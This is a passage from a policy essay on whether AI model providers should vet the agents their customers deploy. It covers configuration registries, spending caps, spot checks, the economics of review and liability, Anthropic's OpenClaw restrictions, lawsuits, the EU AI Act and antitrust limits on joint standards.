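2. How much could the agent spend, send or delete in a day before something other than the model stopped it?
3. Which program or company enforces that limit, and what happens if the check itself fails?
4. When does a run end, and in what state does it leave unfinished work?
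5. Which actions need approval, and what does the person approving them see?
6. What does the agent remember between runs, and who can add to its memory?
7. Which other models, accounts or agents does it use?

The second question is the most useful because the answer is a number, and a deployer has to look for missing limits to work it out. The wholesaler should be able to answer "$5,000". If its limit applied to each order instead of each day, the wholesaler would have to answer "I don't know".

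Some answers are easy to test. A reviewer of the restocking agent could name an order, such as $5,001 worth of tape, and ask the deployer to show the software refusing it. The deployer should send the order directly to the ordering tool. If the order went through the model, the model might decline to place it, and the test wouldn't show whether the code worked.

### Ways to check the hidden parts

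#### Declared configurations

A provider could require deployers to register each agent's configuration and report changes. Anthropic already has a suitable format in Claude Managed Agents, a service in which it runs agents for deployers. According to Anthropic's *Define your agent*, a deployer records the model, system prompt and tools under one identifier, and every change creates a numbered version, with the full history kept available.

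A deployer that runs its own agent could send a version number with each request. The provider could then automatically compare the request's prompt and tools with the registered version. If the wholesaler added a tool for making bank transfers the day after approval, the provider would know the first time a request included it. The comparison would have to ignore harmless differences, such as the date or that morning's stock figures, but it would fix one of the main weaknesses of reviewing an application only once.

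Comparing versions of an agent's configuration would not catch a mistake that occurs when neither the prompt nor the tool definitions have changed. The declared configuration can also differ from what runs in a particular session. Anthropic lets deployers replace the prompt or tools for one session without creating a new version, so a reviewer would need to check the sessions as well as the version history.

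#### Limits on the provider's servers

A provider can be sure of a limit that it enforces itself. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes an optional cap on what a managed agent may spend on Anthropic's services, including the model's tokens, web searches at $10 per 1,000 and running time at $0.08 an hour. Once the total reaches the cap, the agent pauses before its next request to the model. The request in progress can finish, so an agent with a 50-cent cap might stop at 53 cents. Avilla (2026) explains in *Budgets*, a guide for developers, that the feature exists because an unattended agent has no natural point at which it stops spending.

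The cap will therefore stop an agent, but it doesn't count purchases. Ordering $600 worth of tape might use only a few cents of tokens. The deployer can also raise or remove the cap at any time, and on a scheduled agent it applies to each run separately. With a $20 cap and a run every hour, the agent could spend $480 a day on tokens. To rely on the cap when approving an agent, a provider would need to add a daily limit and require deployers to get its consent for any increase.

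The provider could also limit the wholesaler's orders. The model's call to the ordering tool passes through the provider's servers before it reaches the wholesaler, so the provider could add up the prices and hold back any call that would take the day's total over $5,000. This would have worked on Wednesday, when the wholesaler's own check was missing. But it would work only if the tool charged the price stated in the call, and the total would be wrong if the wholesaler's software refused some orders or placed others without using the model.

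#### Agents that the provider hosts

A provider that runs the agent can see how requests relate to one another instead of having to guess. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains that the service supplies the orchestration code and stores each session's history on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Permission policies* says a deployer can let a tool run automatically, require approval for every call, or have Anthropic's server evaluate each call. With the last option, the server blocks any call it classifies as high-risk, and the deployer cannot override the decision.

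Anthropic can therefore verify which approval rule was in force and whether a tool waited for an answer, but not that a manager gave the answer, since the deployer's software sends it. Approval rules also don't apply to custom tools that run in the deployer's application, where the deployer decides whether to carry out each call. If the wholesaler moved its agent to this service but kept its ordering tool, Anthropic would know a lot about the agent but not whether the cap worked.

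Hosting also requires the provider to keep records, so the service is generally unavailable to customers that require zero data retention. These include some of the banks and hospitals whose agents most need checking. Deployers can also delete their session histories, so a provider that wanted to use them as evidence would have to require a minimum retention period.

#### Spot checks

Anyone who read the wholesaler's software would easily notice the missing line of code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose reading an agent's orchestration code, without running the agent, to score the agent's possible impact and the oversight the code allows. They demonstrated the approach on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on a few applications. Reading code is safer than waiting for an agent to misbehave, and it can reveal limits that nobody has tested yet.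 The code doesn't show what a password allows the ordering tool to do, so a reviewer would also need to see the wholesaler's account settings with each supplier.

No provider could inspect every deployer's agents, but it could inspect a random sample. If it inspected 200 agents and found that ten had a declared cap that nothing enforced, it could estimate that about 5% of all such agents had the same fault, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 9%. That estimate would be more informative than knowing that 80% of tool calls seem to come from agents with safeguards. The provider would need a contractual right to inspect, which standard agreements may not give it.

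A spot check shows only how the agent worked that day, and the next update could remove the cap again. Inspectors should also make sure they are testing the live agent, since a company's test system may have strict limits that the live one lacks.

A bank may be able to give better evidence of an agent's spending limits than the deployer can. If the restocking agent can pay only with a card that has a $5,000 daily limit, the limit will apply even if the wholesaler's code has a mistake, and the bank can confirm it without showing the provider any code. The provider would still have to ask whether the agent has access to a second card.

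## Commercial incentives for and against vetting

Spot checks, test accounts and limits on a provider's own servers all cost the provider money, but it gets only part of the benefit. If a review stops an agent from placing three hundred mistaken orders, most of the gain goes to the suppliers. Reviews also annoy the customers whose agents were already fine.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple condition compares these gains and losses. A provider profits from reviewing a deployment before launch when

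p × d × s × H > c + q × m

where:

- p is the chance that the deployment is harmful
- d is the chance that the review prevents the harm
- s is the share of the harm that the provider would bear
- H is the size of the harm
- c is the cost of the review
- q is the chance that a sound customer leaves because of it
- m is the provider's profit margin on that customer

Suppose that one deployment in 1,000 is harmful and would do $10 million of damage, 2% of which would fall on the provider through lawsuits and lost business. If a review prevents the damage half the time, it saves the provider an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $100. But if the review also takes $200 of staff time and drives away one in twenty customers with harmless deployments, each worth $20,000 in margin, it costs the provider an average of about $1,200.

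The same review prevents an average of $5,000 of harm, so the public would want it even if it cost the full $1,200. The cost to the public is probably lower, because a customer who leaves usually moves to another provider, which then earns the margin.

These figures are invented, and changing one at a time gives quite different results:

| | Provider saves | Provider pays or loses | Harm prevented |
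|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $100 | $1,200 | $5,000 |
| 2% of deployments are harmful | $2,000 | $1,200 | $100,000 |
| Provider bears 24% of the harm | $1,200 | $1,200 | $5,000 |
| Four in five rejected deployers launch on a rival's model | $100 | $1,200 | $1,000 |

If the other figures stay the same, review is worth its cost once more than 1.2% of deployments are harmful. This may partly explain why OpenAI reviews customers who want its hacking models but lets most others launch without review.

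If four in five rejected deployers launch on a rival's model, only one rejection in five prevents anything, so for the public, d falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The provider still saves its $100, because anyone who sues over the harm will sue the rival. Rejecting a customer can therefore protect the provider without making anyone else much safer.

Whether rejected deployers move to another provider will depend on what was wrong with their products. A spammer will try the next provider, but a wholesaler that learns its agent has no working spending cap will probably fix the code, since its own money is at risk. The risk of driving customers to other providers is therefore a weaker objection to reviews meant to catch mistakes than to reviews meant to catch criminals.

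### How much liability a platform needs

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) uses an economic model to work out how large the provider's share of the harm should be. In the model, a platform connects firms with users and charges the firms for each interaction. Some firms are harmful and others are safe, and the platform can tell them apart only by spending money on auditing. The more it spends, the more harmful firms it finds and blocks.

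In an invented example of how the model works, a harmful firm earns $100 from each interaction and has a 20% chance of doing $1,000 of damage, so society loses an average of $100 each time. A safe firm earns $60 and has a 1% chance of doing the same damage. Neither firm could pay more than $100 in compensation before going bankrupt.

After expected compensation, the harmful firm keeps $80 per interaction and the safe firm keeps $59. The platform charges $59, the most a safe firm will pay, and harmful firms pay it too. A higher price would drive out the safe firms first, so only auditing can remove the harmful ones. But a platform with no liability has no reason to audit, because it would lose the $59 that each harmful firm pays.

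The result changes if the firms can pay for more of the damage. Harmful firms become the less eager customers once each firm must pay more than

($100 − $60) / (0.20 − 0.01) ≈ $211

of any $1,000 loss. If firms could pay $300, for example, a harmful firm would keep $40 per interaction and a safe one $57. The platform could then charge $57, and the harmful firms would stay away without any auditing.

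When firms can pay only $100, courts can make the platform liable for some of the rest. In the example, the platform starts auditing once it has to pay more than $295 per loss, because a 20% chance of paying $295 offsets its $59 fee. Under Hua and Spier's formula, the ideal amount is $795. The platform then loses an average of $100 on each harmful interaction ($59 − 0.2 × $795), the same amount society loses. If it had to pay the full remaining $900, it would lose $121 and spend more on auditing than the audits were worth.

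Under both the model and the simple condition, giving a provider a small share of liability may have no effect. In the original example, raising the provider's share from 2% to 10% would not change its decision, because the review would still cost the provider more than it saved.

However, Hua and Spier's main model has only one platform, so a firm that it blocks has nowhere else to go. In an extension with two competing platforms, they find that liability can still help, although the ideal amount may be lower. Competition can even lead to too much auditing in this extension, because users choose between the platforms and prefer the safer one. AI model providers face much less of this pressure, because a supplier who receives orders from a wholesaler's agent, for example, didn't choose the agent's model.

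In another extension, the platform sometimes blocks safe firms by mistake. Auditing then costs it revenue from good customers, much like q × m, and Hua and Spier conclude that the platform may need to face more liability before it audits enough. They also consider requiring firms to post a bond or pay a non-refundable application fee, which would make it easier for a platform to deter risky firms. A model provider could similarly ask deployers with few assets for a deposit, though this would exclude some honest startups.

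### What a provider earns from a running agent

The margin m depends heavily on how much customers use the model. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Business customers who pay by usage supplied about 80% of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, a customer who yields a $20,000 margin spends about $23,500.

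A provider that charges by the token earns more when agents keep running. Suppose the restocking agent uses $4 worth of tokens if it stops once the shelves are covered, and $40 worth if it keeps looking for better prices for the rest of the day. A reviewer who insists on a stopping rule would cut the provider's income from that agent by 90%.

Runaway agents can also be bad for business. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand, and the sum is hard to believe because it equals about 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year. But Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) also reports that ServiceNow and Uber had used up their full-year AI token budgets by May.

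Customers with high bills want spending limits. Providers have good reason to offer these limits but less reason to require them. Providers also have little financial interest in what an agent spends on purchases such as packing tape, because that money goes to someone else.

Delay costs the provider money too, since a deployer waiting for approval sends no paid traffic. If the deployer's agent would earn the provider a margin of $20,000 a year, a two-day review costs the provider about $110. A two-month wait, like the one a developer reported on OpenAI's forum in 2022, costs over $3,300 even if the deployer stays.

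Losing customers is more serious for Anthropic because it has large bills of its own to pay. Kahn reports that it has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power from cloud companies, and must pay for much of it whether or not customers use it. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These contracts would also reduce the revenue it risks losing by vetting, because a customer that has already promised to pay is less likely to leave over a review.

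### Cheaper models

A deployer that dislikes a provider's review can use another company's model or run a model itself. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models is "existential and, frankly, escalating". He added that some open models are as good.

Suppose a leading model succeeds on 90% of attempts at a task and costs $1 an attempt, while a downloadable model succeeds on 60% and costs 10 cents. If the deployer can retry failures, a completed task costs about $1.11 on average with the leading model and 17 cents with the downloadable one. And if the deployer runs the downloadable model on its own computers, no model provider can monitor its requests or cut off its access.

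With a price gap like that, q would vary widely between customers. A deployer still paying ten times as much for the leading model presumably needs it, and is unlikely to give it up because of a two-day review. A deployer with an easy task, such as sorting customer emails, can easily leave. Providers may therefore have the most power over agents built for difficult tasks, which most need checking, at least until downloadable models catch up.

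### Showing a product to a competitor

Providers often sell products that compete with their customers'. Anthropic sells access to Claude to companies that make programming tools, and it also sells Claude Code. A thorough review would require those companies to show their orchestration code and plans to a competitor before launch.

Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its services to build a competing product, according to a clause quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. The maker of a programming agent might hesitate to describe the product on a vetting form if the answer could be grounds for losing access.

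Anthropic has cut off competitors before. In June 2025, it withdrew nearly all the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a programming tool, with less than a week's notice. In August, it revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, which OpenAI had reportedly been using to benchmark its own models and test their safety responses. In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor, and a co-founder told them that Anthropic's new policy applied to all its major competitors.

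A company may reasonably refuse to help its rivals. But a deployer can't easily tell whether a provider that rejects its agent is worried about safety or competition, and the provider's own decision-makers may not be entirely sure either. An independent reviewer could reduce the problem by inspecting the code and telling the provider only whether the agent met the standard. The deployer would still have to trust the reviewer to keep its secrets.

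### Anthropic's restrictions on OpenClaw

Anthropic's treatment of outside agent tools in 2026 is an example of gatekeeping that served revenue. One such tool, OpenClaw, is orchestration code that anyone can download to run an agent continuously. It gives a model memory and tools, and lets people talk to the agent through apps such as WhatsApp. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025.

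Many people ran OpenClaw on Claude subscriptions, which cost a fixed $20 to $200 a month, instead of paying by the token through the API. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), the same usage would have cost heavy users more than five times as much through the API. When computing power is scarce, a provider that uses it for subscribers' agents can't sell it at the higher API price.

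Anthropic had begun closing this route in January, when it blocked tools such as OpenCode that falsely identified themselves as Claude Code. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic justified the block by saying these tools caused bugs and usage patterns it could not diagnose. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw usage under its subscriptions. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not built subscriptions for such usage and was managing its capacity.

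A useful test of a restriction like this is whether a customer can avoid it by paying more. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that people could keep using Claude with OpenClaw if they paid for each use. An agent could therefore keep its memory and its access to its owner's messages, and still run without a stopping point. Anthropic was restricting how people paid for the agent, and Cherny did not present the change as a safety measure.

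The restriction also exempted Claude Code, which subscriptions continued to cover. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open-source tools. Anthropic had blocked similar tools a month before he joined OpenAI in February, though his move made the timing of the new restriction look suspicious. Scarce capacity and competition would each have given Anthropic a reason for the policy.

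A long-running agent earns a provider money through an API that charges by the token, but costs it money under a flat-price subscription. The provider may therefore welcome such agents on its API and object to them on its subscriptions, although they are equally dangerous on both.

Still, a rule made for revenue can help with safety. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* tells developers who build products on Claude to use API keys, and forbids them to route requests through their users' subscriptions. A developer with its own key has an account that Anthropic can investigate and suspend. The January block also showed that Anthropic could recognise outside software and cut it off, although it mistakenly banned some accounts. But recognising software like OpenCode is much easier than finding out whether an agent's spending cap works.

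#### How many customers left

The restrictions also give some evidence about q. OpenCode's creator quickly announced that he was working with OpenAI to let its subscribers use his tool. In May, when Anthropic proposed a separate monthly credit for outside tools, some users said they were switching to OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free use. In the forum post *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a customer complained that Google was blocking people who paid for its programming tool while newer rivals such as Kimi and MiniMax advertised that they worked with OpenClaw.

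Angry posts don't show how many customers left. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, which included the January and April restrictions, was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. Some customers may have left, but new ones more than replaced them. The people affected also faced a large price rise, which is a much stronger reason to leave than having to fill out a form or wait briefly.

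Anthropic retreated somewhat. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that the company paused the May plan on 15 June, and that use of third-party apps still counted towards subscription limits. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans.

### Lawsuits

A court can raise s by making a provider pay for harm a deployer caused. American courts have disagreed about when to hold other kinds of platform liable. Hua and Spier describe a 2019 ruling that Amazon was not a traditional seller and so was not strictly liable for a product sold by an outside merchant. In 2021, a California court took the opposite view in a case about a defective hoverboard, even though the merchant had shipped it directly to the buyer. It reasoned that Amazon was "well situated to take cost-effective measures" to prevent accidents. A lawyer could make much the same argument about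 a model provider that can suspend any account within minutes.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Google's position was closer to that of a model provider. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued Google and the maker of the chatbot app he had been using. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app and helped integrate it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

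Google's ties to the app were unusually close, since it had hired the founders and licensed their technology. A provider that only sells API access is much less involved in a deployer's product. Reviewing the product's design and asking for changes would make it more involved, and a plaintiff might use the review as evidence. Lawsuits could therefore discourage vetting unless courts also gave providers some credit for vetting carefully.

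None of these cases established a duty to inspect customers. A provider worried about being sued can also demand a stronger indemnity from its deployers, which costs less than reviewing them. But an indemnity is a poor substitute for review when the deployer could not pay, and Hua and Spier's argument for platform liability is strongest for those deployers.

### Reputation and public benefit

Bad publicity affects providers even when no one goes to court. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Listing a risk in a prospectus costs a company little, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic will spend money to reduce that risk.

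OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy a day after a consumer group's report is better evidence that publicity influences providers. Publicity works only when people learn whose model a product uses, and it works better when the story is memorable. An agent that wrongly rejects 2% of loan applications may do more harm than a teddy bear that talks about sex, but the teddy bear is more likely to make headlines that name the provider.

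A provider can also gain customers by refusing one. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) says that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon helped Claude briefly reach the top of the US App Store. The new users were mostly consumers, though, and Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. Refusing a wholesaler because its agent lacked a budget would also be unlikely to win much public admiration.

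Anthropic's legal form gives it another reason to vet. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors could therefore justify a review that loses money but protects other people. To justify the review in the original example, they would have to count a little over a fifth of other people's losses as the company's own. The duty does not specify a fraction or require Anthropic to check its deployers.

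### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives model companies duties of their own, but most of them concern the model. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to the European market, public safety or fundamental rights. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. It names four risks that they must always assess:

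- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Under the code, a provider must test how its model behaves with tools attached and keep gathering evidence after release. It may also need access controls. A provider could meet some of these requirements by vetting the customers who use a dangerous model, but the code lets it choose other measures. A $60,000 overspend by a restocking agent is far too small to count as a systemic risk.

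The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems cover particular uses, such as hiring and education, in more detail. Their main duties fall on the company that builds the system and the organisation that uses it. If a recruitment firm builds an agent on Claude to screen job applicants, the firm has to manage the agent's risks and arrange human oversight.

An amendment adopted in June 2026 requires AI providers to help some of the companies that build on their systems. If a company adapts a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use, it takes over the provider's legal duties, and the original provider must then supply documentation, explain the system's known failures and give access for testing. In a vetting scheme, the company would instead have to give the provider information about its agent.

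The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. It therefore has a reason to prohibit these uses but no duty to check whether customers comply. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. So the Act may encourage a provider to vet customers for its most dangerous models, but it does not require it to approve or inspect each deployer's agent.

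### Common standards and antitrust law

If every provider required the same review, a sound customer could not avoid it by switching. Anthropic seems to think about some other safety measures this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will not slow down developing its most advanced models unless the whole industry does.

In the original example, a universal review would reduce q to zero and the provider's cost from $1,200 to $200. The provider would still lose money, because the review would save it only $100. But if four providers accepted one independent review and split the $200 bill, each would pay $50, which is less than the $100 it would save.

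The provider would lose that advantage if just one sound customer in 400 left to run a downloadable model, because the lost margin would average $50. Common standards could remove most of the competitive penalty for vetting, but only among the companies that adopted them.

Deployers could also apply to one provider after another until one approved them. If four providers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a harmful agent, it would get past at least one of them about 94% of the time. Providers using the same standard would tend to notice the same faults, so the real figure would be lower. But to stop deployers from doing this, providers would have to tell one another whom they had rejected, or accept a single reviewer's decision.

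An American company may usually decide on its own not to serve a customer, but a joint refusal can violate the Sherman Act, an antitrust law that bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dressmakers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court found the boycott illegal and said it would have been illegal even if copying were unlawful. Providers would take a similar risk if they agreed to blacklist every deployer that one of them had rejected.

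A safety purpose would not automatically protect providers from antitrust law if they agreed not to compete by offering faster or easier approval. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and it could reject a similar defense from providers.

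Publishing a shared list of questions for deployers is much safer, provided that each company decides for itself whether to use it and whom to supply. Courts normally weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. The process for setting the standard also has to be fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a safety association's meeting with their supporters to vote down a plastic rival, and the Court held that they could be liable. Model providers that also sell agents would be tempted to write a standard that their own products met most easily.

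Sharing evidence about abusive customers carries more antitrust risk than publishing a standard and less than organising a boycott. The risk is lower if providers share only what they need to detect abuse, leave out prices and business plans, and make their own decisions about customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, asked the US government to publish guidance on this for companies that rent out computing power. They wanted these companies to verify large customers and report high-risk ones to the government, which would reduce the need for rivals to exchange names.

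Banking offers a more direct precedent. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American banks from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering under set conditions. Congress could give model providers similar protection, or it could require them to carry out the reviews. If the law required reviews, providers would not need to agree among themselves to do them, and no provider covered by the law could win customers by skipping them.
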